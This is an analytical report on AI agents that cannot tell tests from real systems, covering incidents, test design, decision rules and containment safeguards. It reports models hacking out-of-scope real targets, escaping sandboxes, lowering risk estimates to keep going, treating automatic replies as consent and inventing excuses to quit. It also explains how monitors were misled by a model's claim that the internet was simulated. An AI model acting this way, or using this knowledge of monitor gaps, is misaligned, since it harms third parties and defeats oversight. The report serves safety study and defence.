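The 32-point gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 is thus a poor measure of how differently they would behave on the real internet. Astra's rate may be too high because it did not believe the simulation was real, and Opus 5.5's may be too low because it recognised the test.

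The figure for Astra also differs between reports. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reported 29% in September, and AISI's later investigation reported 32%. Neither report explains the difference. The September figure comes from five runs of each scenario and the later one from three, and chance alone could easily produce a three-point gap with samples of that size. The grading may also have differed, since AISI staff classified the stages by hand in September and the later investigation used Opus 5.

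OpenAI's system card reports a much lower attack rate, 12% (60 of 499 runs), for a still earlier version, before AISI made its simulations more realistic. If Astra attacked only because it recognised the simulation, more realism should have lowered the rate, but the rate rose. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because AISI changed several things at once, including the number of turns allowed per run.

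### Making tests look like real work

Developers can make a test convincing by building it from real use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and asks a new model to write a replacement. OpenAI then looks for misconduct in the new replies and estimates how often it will occur after release. This corresponds to q = 1 in the marker calculation, because each test contains almost everything the model could have seen in the original conversation.

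By OpenAI's measure, the method works well for ordinary chat. GPT-5.2 judged that 5.1% of the simulated conversations looked like evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), also compared how often the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test or its grading. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within 2.6 times the real one.

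OpenAI also compared its forecasts with what happened after release. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the typical estimate of how often a model would misbehave was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

Replaying conversations can miss dangerous behaviour. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a catastrophic action could be rarer than that. The method also simulates only one reply at a time, while the PyPI attack built up over more than a thousand actions. People may also use a new model differently from the old one.

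Outside testers also cannot see a company's private conversations. OpenAI tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so outsiders could still learn something useful from public data.

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, networks and earlier tool results. Repeating their tool calls on live systems could do damage, so OpenAI has another model invent the results. That model gets the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to some services. A judge shown a real and a simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

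The simulation was less convincing for Astra. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness far more often than the original traffic did. OpenAI trusts the judge's figure more than the comparison of evaluation awareness because several models had produced the original traffic. But Astra may detect flaws that an older judge misses.

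OpenAI checked whether this awareness could explain why Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation. When it excluded every task in which either model had voiced evaluation awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer. Voiced awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though awareness that Astra did not express in its reasoning might.

Other testers remove giveaways one at a time. AISI used a model to run its simulations and gave it tools for details it often got wrong, such as the long codes that identify files. If the tested model noticed an error, the simulating model could return to an earlier point and produce a better result. The tested model then continued with no record of what it had noticed.

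This can correct real errors, but it doesn't help when a model invents them. Astra correctly found a bug in a simulated test for human visitors. It also declared a file's code artificial on the grounds that it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the code had 64. A model that sees nonexistent faults could also dismiss a real system as artificial.

The simulated lunar habitat shows how testers can overestimate how well they have disguised a test. After the experimenter fixed defects such as a frozen clock, agents almost never mentioned a simulation in their reports. But *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* also examined the reasoning of the models that revealed it, and Grok 4.7's reasoning referred to a simulation before any attack began in 75% of episodes, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6 under the same prompt.

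Those references to a simulation did not predict how Grok 4.7 behaved; the source of its instructions mattered far more. When malicious instructions arrived through a channel it had been told to trust, it cut off life support in all six episodes, five of which contained an earlier reference to a simulation. When the same instructions came as a message from a peer, it never cut off life support, though five of the six episodes again contained such a reference.

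When agents still suspect a test in some runs, testers sometimes set those runs aside. In a series of simulated audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts where the model never said it was in an evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges that this cannot rule out subtler awareness.

Some tests may be impossible to disguise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many dangerous behaviours could occur only in high-stakes jobs that nobody yet gives to models. A model given such a job can reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the files and tools are.

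### The case for keeping tests indistinguishable

The strictest answer to the conflict is to give agents no way of telling tests from deployments. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to explain what this would achieve. In its example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests and plans to use it 10,000 times. The company releases the assistant only if it never writes insecure code in a test. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and wants to write such code.

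Suppose a coding assistant is as likely to be misaligned as not, and it is given 1,000 tests that check for insecure code. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in 1% of tasks, whether or not they were tests, it would almost certainly fail at least one test. Passing all 1,000 would therefore reduce the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognises tests can pass them all and then write insecure code in every real task, so a perfect score would leave the odds at even.

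Now suppose that the assistant is just as calculating but cannot recognise a test. It has to choose one rate of misconduct, r, for both tests and real tasks. It passes with probability (1 − r)^1,000 and, if released, writes insecure code about 10,000r times. The expected number of insecure programs is therefore 10,000r(1 − r)^1,000. This peaks at about 3.7, when r is 1/1,001, compared with 10,000 for an assistant that can spot the tests. Tests that a misaligned agent cannot tell from real tasks therefore limit the harm it does, even if they fail to catch it.

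This argument requires the agent to be uncertain whether it is in a simulation. The agent must also not remember whether it has already been through one, as *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. An assistant that remembers passing its tests could infer that it is now in real use. Most language models start each conversation without memories of earlier ones, but an agent that keeps notes between tasks may remember earlier tests.

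The main objection to these tests is that they are hard to keep indistinguishable from real systems. Kovařík and colleagues themselves describe an arms race between computer viruses, which try to detect decoy machines, and antivirus companies, which build better decoys. Testers may face a similar race as each generation of models gets better at recognising tests.

Realistic tests can also make agents more likely to mistake real systems for tests. The more often a model encounters perfect copies of GitHub in training and tests, the less reason it has to believe that the real GitHub is real. Mythos 5 reasoned in much the same way when it dismissed real websites as an elaborate simulation. Testers can limit this problem by using their most realistic tests rarely, but developers cannot if they also train models on those tests.

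### Labelling only the capability tests

One compromise is to label tests of ability truthfully and leave only alignment tests unlabelled. It seems to have no prominent advocate, although common practice is close to it. AISI, for example, tells the model in its prompts that it is in a capture-the-flag competition.

Tests of hacking skill and tests of alignment need the model to hold different beliefs about whether its target is real. A tester measuring hacking skill wants the model to try its hardest, but the model may hold back if it believes it could harm a real company. That restraint is what a tester measuring alignment wants to see.

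With this division, the absence of a label would also remain a fairly reliable sign of production. Suppose an agent meets 500 real situations, 450 capability tests and 50 alignment tests. If only the capability tests are labelled, 550 situations have no label, and 500 of them are real. An unlabelled situation is then 91% likely to be real, the same figure as for q = 0.1.

One objection to labelling tests truthfully is that a model may deliberately do badly once it knows its ability is being measured. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a case in which Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then suspected that the real test was of its honesty and answered correctly. A truthful label might have removed that suspicion and led to a misleadingly low score.

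The summer's incidents raise a more serious objection. Anthropic's and AISI's models knew that they were in hacking exercises, and some of them attacked real people and companies anyway. The label correctly described the exercise, but the models could also reach systems outside it. A capability label is safe only if it also states where the exercise ends and the network enforces that limit.

The two kinds of test also overlap. AISI's 100 scenarios look like capability tests to the model, but they test whether it stays in scope. If testers had to label every genuine capability test and could never use that label elsewhere, they could no longer run this kind of alignment test.

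### Stating permission instead of reality

Another approach is to tell an agent what it may do without telling it whether anything is real. The same statement of permissions can be true in both a test and production, so testers can include it in every test without making it less reliable or revealing that it is a test.

Souly and colleagues supply the best evidence for this, though they do not propose it as a general policy. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most often, they added one line to the user's message saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In the earlier version that OpenAI's system card describes, a more explicit scope cut them from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500.

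These results agree with Anthropic's experiments on Opus 4.7, in which a banner forbidding access had a large effect and proof that the company was real had almost none. A clear scope is not a complete solution, however, since Astra still attacked in about 8% of the selected runs.

Astra also inferred permission too readily. In the ten scenarios without the extra line, it asked the user to approve a specific action in 82% of runs. The test software always replied automatically with the same instruction to continue and use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting that it was automatic. Asking for approval is useful only if someone can answer, and an agent's software should not send a reply that looks like consent when nobody has read the question.

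A statement of permission cannot correct every mistake about the environment. An agent with permission to delete records in staging may still open the production database by accident and believe it is allowed to delete records there. Many real tasks also have no complete list of permitted systems, so it is worth testing how a model handles unclear instructions, and a tester who clarified them could no longer measure this.

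### Counting misconduct in a simulation

Testers also have to decide how to treat misconduct by a model that has correctly said its surroundings are simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure. Models in the July incidents said the same about real people and real services, so the claim is not strong evidence that a model can tell a simulation from reality. A tester who dismissed every attack accompanied by this claim would have dismissed a simulated attack like the one a model later made on the maintainer.

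Souly and colleagues add that leaving the scope breaks the user's instructions whether or not the target exists. Astra's reasoning also supports their case, because Astra often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked after saying that it should treat the effects as real.

The opposing argument is that a model may behave differently when it is sure nobody can be hurt. In OpenAI's system card, AISI acknowledges that if Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in reality. OpenAI's comparison with contaminated tests also supports this argument, since testers usually discount a contaminated score.

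The two views conflict less if testers separate whether a failure can happen from how often it happens. Astra's attacks are good evidence that it will break a stated scope, because the scope was the same whether or not Astra believed the target was real. However, they give little reason to expect that it would attack real maintainers in 32% of similar exercises. To estimate that rate, AISI would need either a simulation that Astra seldom doubts or evidence that its doubts do not affect its behaviour.

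## How an agent can act safely when it cannot tell

Many live systems aren't labeled as live, and alignment testers have good reasons to leave some tests unlabeled, so an agent will sometimes have to act without knowing whether a system is real. It can still choose well, because the right choice also depends on how much the action would achieve and how much damage it could do.

### A rule for acting under doubt

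Let p be the probability that the system is real, H the harm the action would do if it is, and B the benefit of acting. The expected harm is pH, so the agent should proceed only if pH is less than B. This simplifies the earlier rule for continuing an attack by counting the full benefit even if the system is real, which makes almost no difference when H is much larger than B.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a database that is 95% likely to be a disposable copy and 5% likely to be real. Finishing the job is worth 10, and deleting a real database would do harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 5% of 1,000, or 50, so deleting it is worth 10 − 50 = −40. Stopping is worth 0, so the agent should stop even though the database is probably a copy.

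Checking first can be better than either option. If a check lowers the payoff by 1 and reveals whether the database is disposable, the agent deletes it only in the 95% of cases where it is. The expected payoff of checking is therefore 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

| Choice | Result if the database is real | Result if it is disposable | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | −990 | 10 | −40 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
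| Check, then decide | −1 | 9 | 8.5 |

With these values, checking is the best choice whenever p is between about 0.1% and 90%. The agent therefore doesn't need an accurate estimate of p, as long as it recognizes some real chance of doing damage.

### When the agent supplies its own numbers

The rule fails if the agent adjusts the numbers to suit its plan. Mythos 5 did this when Anthropic asked why it was continuing its PyPI run even though it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. It had said that it would not take its next step against a real target, but it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less instead of stopping.

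If the harm is 100 times the benefit, as in the database example, the agent should stop whenever the probability that the target is real is above 1%. The model lowered its estimate from 5% to roughly 1% without any new evidence about the target. A malicious package on a public registry could easily do more than 100 times as much harm as finishing an exercise is worth, in which case even 1% would be too high to proceed.

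The model gave three other reasons for continuing. One was that its next step, registering a throwaway account, was not itself the harmful act. This reasoning compares the harm of one step with the benefit of the whole plan. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each with an expected harm of 5, and is worth 10 if it succeeds. Each step passes the rule on its own because 5 is less than 10, but the whole plan has an expected harm of 250.

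The model's second reason was that it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine. But it would judge what looked genuine with the same biased reasoning. In the original run, where nobody had asked it to justify itself, it needed a phone number to register an e-mail address and looked for one instead of aborting.

Finally, the model promised that its package would only gather information, which understates the possible harm. In the original run, that information included a security firm's credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's database.

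The exchange was typical of the model, which withdrew its doubt in 56% of such exchanges and stopped or scaled down its actions in 7%.

As a possible reason, Järviniemi and colleagues hypothesise that training may favour models that reach conclusions partly because those conclusions help them complete a task. If so, asking a model to calculate more carefully may only give it more places to adjust the result. In one of their simulated continuations of the attack on the open-source maintainer, Claude Opus 5 wrote "Given the risk of harming real people, I should weigh", and listed evidence on both sides. It then investigated further, concluded that the maintainer was simulated and continued the attack.

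A check has the same weakness if the agent interprets the result itself. Suppose the agent in the database example runs the check and still mistakes a real database for a test one with probability m. Each mistake is 990 worse than stopping, and the database is real 5% of the time, so the check is worth 8.5 − 49.5m. If m is above about 17%, the agent would do better to stop without checking.

The internal research model ran its own tests of whether the internet was real, and in 75% of Anthropic's replays it concluded that the internet was simulated. At that error rate, the check would be worth about −29, not much better than deleting the database without checking. A useful check needs an answer that the agent cannot easily reinterpret, such as the environment's name returned by the system that holds the data.

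Even an unbiased agent would find H hard to estimate, because rare outcomes can account for most of it. Suppose an action does harm of 10 in 99 cases out of 100 and harm of 100,000 in the remaining case. The average harm is about 1,010, but an agent that considers only the usual outcome will estimate it at 10. Mythos 5 could not have predicted that security firms would be the ones to install its package.

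### Treating consequences as real

Simpler rules rely on fewer estimates that an agent could dispute. One such rule is to treat every consequence as real unless there is good reason not to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the company's public description of how its models should behave, told a model to "act as if side effects will manifest in reality unless explicitly instructed otherwise". This applied even when the model was probably in a simulation, in training or being evaluated.

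This amounts to setting p at 100%. The agent then acts only if the benefit is greater than the harm the action would do to a real system, and it gains nothing by persuading itself that the system is fake.

OpenAI justified the rule by saying that consistent behaviour across training, evaluation and deployment makes models reliable and lets testers measure their safety properly. Consistent behaviour would also ease the conflict between labelling live systems and disguising tests, because testers lose little when an agent recognises a test if it behaves the same way on live systems.

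The rule's weak point is its exception for explicit instructions. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and a model could read this as an instruction to disregard side effects. The rule would then have given no protection in the PyPI incident. A safer exception would cover only systems that the instructions name, so that a model could not take a statement about the exercise as permission to attack a public registry.

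Anthropic's assessment of the incidents similarly calls it concerning for a model to infer that aggressive actions are acceptable in a simulation, even if the model is right about being in one, because models may be unable to reliably tell simulations from real systems.

OpenAI has since reorganised its specification around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

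### Asking who gave permission

An agent can also ask whether an action is authorised instead of whether its target is real. It can often find the answer in its instructions, and the answer is the same in a test and in production.

OpenAI's 2025 specification required an agent and its user to share a clear understanding of which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. If the agent could not finish its task within those limits, it had to tell the user and ask for wider ones, even if exceeding them seemed to be in the user's interest. Hacking, deception and acquiring resources required explicit authorisation. Under that last condition, the absence of any instruction about PyPI would not have given Mythos 5 permission to publish its package.

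The agent has to ask precisely what it is authorised to do. In one exchange, Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to test the real company's system. The model put the probability at 95%, reasoning that taking part in an exercise with a set target was itself the authorisation. Anthropic then asked who specifically had granted that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system. The model answered that it did not cover such a system, and that it should have stopped as soon as it realised it had reached one. It also listed things it should not have done, including a request that had probably deleted a user's account.

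Both questions were about permission, but only the second required the model to identify a specific permission it had been given. An agent that asks itself the second question before acting can less easily treat a general instruction as consent. When Anthropic resampled with the lack of permission made explicit, the model mostly left the company alone.

### Checking before irreversible steps

A third rule is to check before doing anything that cannot be undone. OpenAI's 2025 specification recommended backing up data, completing successful dry runs and preferring actions that are easy to reverse. In its example, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional e-mails. The assistant offers to archive them instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

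Making an action reversible reduces H, so it helps even if the agent can't learn whether the system is real. Suppose the agent in the database example can make a backup, which reduces the value of the task by 1, and restoring from it would limit the harm to 20. Deleting the database is then worth 10 − 1 − 0.05 × 20 = 8, almost as much as a perfect check. The backup must survive the deletion, unlike the automatic snapshots that AWS deleted along with Grigorev's database. A backup also can't help with actions such as sending an e-mail or publishing a package, because the agent can't control what other people do next.

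Each rule would probably have prevented some of the recorded incidents, but none would have prevented all of them.

| Incident | Treat consequences as real | Ask who authorised this action | Check before an irreversible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a package on PyPI | Yes, unless the model took the prompt's mention of a simulation as an exception | Yes, because the prompt did not name PyPI as a target | Only if the model read the result fairly |
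| Opus 4.7 attacks a company | No, because it knew the company was real | Yes, because nobody had granted access to the company | No, if it only checked whether the company was real |
| PocketOS agent deletes a volume | Probably not, because it thought the deletion would affect only staging | Yes, because nobody had asked it to delete anything | Yes, if it looked up which environments used the volume |
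| DataTalks.Club platform is destroyed | No, because nobody thought the platform was a test | Probably not, because Grigorev had asked for duplicates to be deleted | Yes, if someone read Terraform's list |

### A way to give up

Under all these rules, an agent must sometimes stop, so stopping has to be possible. In the database example, stopping is worth 0 only if the agent loses nothing by it. If training or instructions have made giving up seem as bad as a loss of 50, the agent will prefer to act, because acting is worth −40.

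Anthropic's replays of the internal research model show how much an acceptable way to stop can help. The instructions gave the model a command to end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid justification.

When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model found that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of replays. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was at least somewhat hesitant to attack systems that might be real.

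The earlier result can be explained without that. When the target disappeared, the model had a broken task and a permitted way out, which was reason enough to leave, whatever it believed about the internet. This is encouraging for safety because the exit worked before the model had to judge what was real. The drop to 40% suggests that an exit is most useful early, before the model has found another way to continue, though both figures come from replays of a single run.

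The abort command also has to work. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times, but the command was broken, and the model went on to enter someone else's machine.

An easy exit may lead a model to abandon hard tasks that it could finish. Anthropic's experiment cannot measure this, because its task was impossible. But Mythos 5's training showed signs of the problem: of the episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, 18.6% involved a manufactured excuse to give up. It therefore makes sense to require a valid justification for quitting, particularly if someone can check it against the state of the environment.

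Models can also learn to stop without a special command, and training that rewards stopping seems to help. Anthropic gave eight models simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system administration. None of the tasks could be completed without probing or breaking out of the sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The high rate for Mythos 5 also indicates that models push past boundaries outside hacking exercises.

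### What caution costs

An agent that stops at every doubt would be of little use, so agents should reserve caution for actions that could do serious or permanent damage. Most of what agents do, such as editing a draft or reading a log, does little harm even on a live system. Under the decision rule, if an action's harm is 5 and its benefit is 10, the agent should go ahead even if it is certain that the system is real.

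Asking also carries a risk, because unnecessary questions can make users less careful when they answer important ones. OpenAI warned in 2025 that asking users to confirm trivial actions could lead them to approve everything automatically. In the database example, asking becomes worse than stopping once the user approves more than about one in six deletions of real databases.

Developers also have a commercial reason to discourage questions. Training for the released version of Mythos 5 penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and Anthropic's staff found that version much more usable. Such a penalty is harmless if it teaches a model which questions matter, but a model could instead learn to guess when it should ask.

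Security work is a harder case, because a break-in is harmful if the target is real. If an agent must treat every target as real, it might refuse legitimate exercises, and testers would then underestimate what it can do. Human security testers routinely break into real companies' systems with permission, under contracts that list which systems they may attack. An agent can do the same if its instructions list the permitted targets, and it doesn't need to believe that they are fake. But when the instructions are vague, a careful agent will sometimes refuse work that its user would have approved.

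Even a model that knows the rule may not follow it. In AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning repeated OpenAI's rule about side effects almost word for word, including the point that it applies in evaluations. Souly and colleagues report that Astra often said it should treat the environment as real but did not consistently refrain from attacking. It justified its attacks as designed to be harmless, not explicitly forbidden or the only route left.

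None of these justifications depends on the target being fake. The first rests on a lower estimate of harm, the second on assumed permission, and the third on valuing success more because the alternatives have failed. Astra also often believed, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated, which may explain some of the attacks. But OpenAI wrote its rule to cover that situation too, and Astra had repeated that part of it.

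## Safeguards that do not rely on the agent's judgement

GPT-6 Astra could repeat OpenAI's rule about side effects and still break it. Operators therefore also need protections that make harmful actions impossible or reversible, whatever the agent believes.

### Credentials that work in one environment only

If a staging credential doesn't work in production, an agent that mistakes production for staging gets an error and the data survives. But the PocketOS agent's token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, the widest of the four access levels Abdelwahab lists.

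Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through its own MCP server. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the server issues short-lived tokens that are never stored in a file. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, and it could bypass the server if it found an old account-wide token. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in writing that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

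Replit began separating development from production within days of Lemkin's loss, at first as a beta feature, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases*, the agent can change the development database but can access only a read-only copy of the production database. Changes to the database's structure reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

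With this arrangement, the command that emptied Lemkin's database would have reached only development data. But the restriction covers only databases that Replit manages. If a user has stored the address and password of an outside database in the app's settings, the agent may still be able to change that database.

### Networks with no route out

In August, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, to contain the models it tested. It paused security tests of unreleased models by outside organisations and wrote rules for those organisations.

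By default, a test must now run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. Before the first run, the tester has the model try to escape the sandbox, offline and under close supervision. Prompts must state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, which would make the claim false.

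A network is harder to isolate when agents need something from outside it. OpenAI's sandboxes could reach an internal service that downloaded software packages and had its own internet connection, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident used it to get out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new controls designed so that breaking into one service does not by itself give an agent internet access.

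According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, by October the company had built offline environments for training and evaluation and had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, so even a carefully built sandbox needs further safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring now stops a job automatically if a model reaches the internet, and a separate mechanism halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

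AISI had opened its network on purpose. It is now adding the fine-grained controls it already used in its other evaluations, and it requires a justification for any internet access. Such controls could, for example, let an agent download a tool from GitHub but stop it from posting there.

AISI and Anthropic also now check that a task can be solved as intended, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way round it. OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face incident support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) before the incident, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their shared messages during it.

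### Confirmation, delayed deletion and backups

Some agents are supposed to change production, so their operators can't lock them out of it. For these agents, a person can confirm each irreversible action before it happens. Crane complained that Railway's API required no confirmation, not even typing "DELETE". But an agent can type "DELETE" too, so the confirmation has to go through a channel that the agent can't use. It also has to show what the command will affect. Railway's own agent does roughly this by holding destructive operations for the user to review.

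Requiring confirmation would probably have saved the PocketOS database, because Crane had not asked for any deletion. It is less certain to have saved Grigorev's platform, because he thought the destroy command made sense and might have answered yes to a plain yes-or-no question. A list that named the live database would have given him a better chance of noticing the mistake.

Delayed deletion protects data even if both the person and the agent are wrong. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. The delay now also applies to backups, and Railway e-mails customers a link to cancel a deletion. PocketOS noticed its loss at once, so it could have used such a link.

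The delay applies to deleting volumes, not to deleting the data inside them. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a live database asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received, and was told that the cases were very different because PocketOS had lost a whole volume. Lemkin's records also disappeared from a database that continued to exist, so a delay on deleting volumes would not have helped him, though Replit's rollback did.

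Delayed deletion can also confuse whoever issued the command. A Railway customer, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still in the list, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the deletions were failing, and kept repeating the command. The volumes were in their 48-hour waiting period. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more drastic way to delete them.

PocketOS and Grigorev both recovered their data from copies they had not arranged themselves. It is more dependable to keep backups in a separate account whose password is not stored anywhere the agent can read.

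### Why a monitor can share the agent's mistake

A monitor is a second system, often another language model, that watches an agent and raises an alarm or blocks an action. A monitor adds little protection if it relies on the agent's own account of whether the agent is in a test or a real system.

Anthropic tested two existing monitors on its three main incidents. Neither had been running when the incidents happened. The first, an offline monitor, reviews transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage and extreme recklessness. The second, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, judges each proposed action before it runs.

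| Incident | Actions the auto-mode classifier would have blocked | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a package | 66% | Probably missed the incident; it flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company | 55% | Caught it; it flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model attacks neighbouring machines | 7% | Caught it, because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

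In the Mythos 5 transcript, the offline monitor classified the model's actions as permitted because the model had repeatedly stated that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, which shows that it could recognise the attack from what the model did.

Hiding the chain of thought from a monitor is an incomplete safeguard because it can also hide evidence of harm. In the internal research model's transcript, the monitor did not flag the tool calls and results alone, perhaps because they did not show that anyone had been harmed. The model's written reasoning revealed the harm. A monitor could judge each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if either version looks dangerous. This would produce more false alarms, and Anthropic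 has not reported trying it.

The classifier's 7% figure seems to have a similar cause. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and the classifier is instructed not to block the intended activities of such exercises. The model had mistaken strangers' machines for practice targets, and the classifier, working from the same transcript, had little evidence of the mistake.

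The low denial rate also makes it unlikely that a person would have found out, because auto mode asks the user only after it has denied three actions in a row. If denials were independent, three consecutive actions would all be denied about 29% of the time at the Mythos 5 rate (0.66³), but only about once in 2,900 times at 7%. Real denials probably cluster, so these figures are rough. In a limited number of reruns, the internal model rarely continued its attack after a block, so a single early block might have stopped the attack.

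OpenAI had more success with monitors that read the chain of thought. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Those agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope, so a monitor reading their reasoning would have had accurate information. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well the system would detect a new kind of failure.

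Other evidence can be collected without relying on the agent. AISI's alarm came from network traffic that looked wrong regardless of what the agent thought it was doing. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run a live monitor that watches network activity as well as the model's thinking and actions, and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. Anthropic's new classifier blocks an attempt to leave the sandbox before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, but gives no rates.

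OpenAI also now requires staff to pause the work after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Faster alarms would not have been enough in July. An internal team had noticed some of the agents' forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security incident did not know the significance of that access.

### What the safeguards cost

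An agent confined to a copy can miss faults that exist only in the original. When a user publishes an app on Replit, for instance, Replit copies table changes to production but not database triggers (small programs that run when data changes). An app that relies on a trigger could work in development and fail in production, and an agent that saw only development would find nothing wrong. Replit's read-only copy of production is a sensible compromise because it lets the agent investigate a fault without being able to make it worse.

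Security tests lose realism in the same way, and an agent tested without internet access may look less capable than it is.

The more confirmations an agent requests, the more likely its user is to approve them out of habit. Suppose an agent makes 400 tool calls a day and asks for approval each time. If its user spent ten seconds on each request, they would spend over an hour a day approving mostly harmless actions, and would soon stop reading the requests. If the agent asked only before deleting stored data, there might be two requests a day, and the user would have time to check both. None of the companies has published a figure for how often users approve requests without reading them.

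Strict blocks can also stop legitimate work. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which screen its released models for misuse, would have blocked all three main incidents within the first 7,000 tokens. But the instructions, which described an offensive security exercise, probably triggered them, so they would have stopped a legitimate exercise just as quickly. Anthropic leaves these classifiers and auto mode out of its security tests because they flag so much. When Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers on only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the models reached the internet.

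Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimated in August at roughly 20% of the amount used by the work being monitored. OpenAI had also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, and a significant number of other jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments.

### Containment or better behaviour?

Some security practitioners think containment is the only lesson. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, calls the Anthropic incidents the "same containment story" as the Hugging Face breach. The models got in through weak passwords, exposed pages and reused credentials, and McKerchar argues that the controls that stop a human intruder also stop an AI agent. On this view, permission to attack one target does not limit where an agent goes,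 so operators should assume it can reach the whole internet until they have shown that their containment prevents this. Rosenquist (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, doubts that AI companies understand cybersecurity well enough to provide that containment.

Anthropic accepts that isolation would have prevented its incidents, but says that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail." OpenAI goes further in its system card for GPT-6 Astra and calls alignment the primary means of preventing misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer.

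The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence against relying on containment alone. The agents had no open connection and broke out through previously unknown flaws. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the incident showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Models can also behave much better without any change to their containment. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt.

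Good behaviour is hard to verify in advance. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The newest model stopped on its own, which encouraged McKerchar, but Anthropic's later reruns suggest that this was luck. AISI concludes that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

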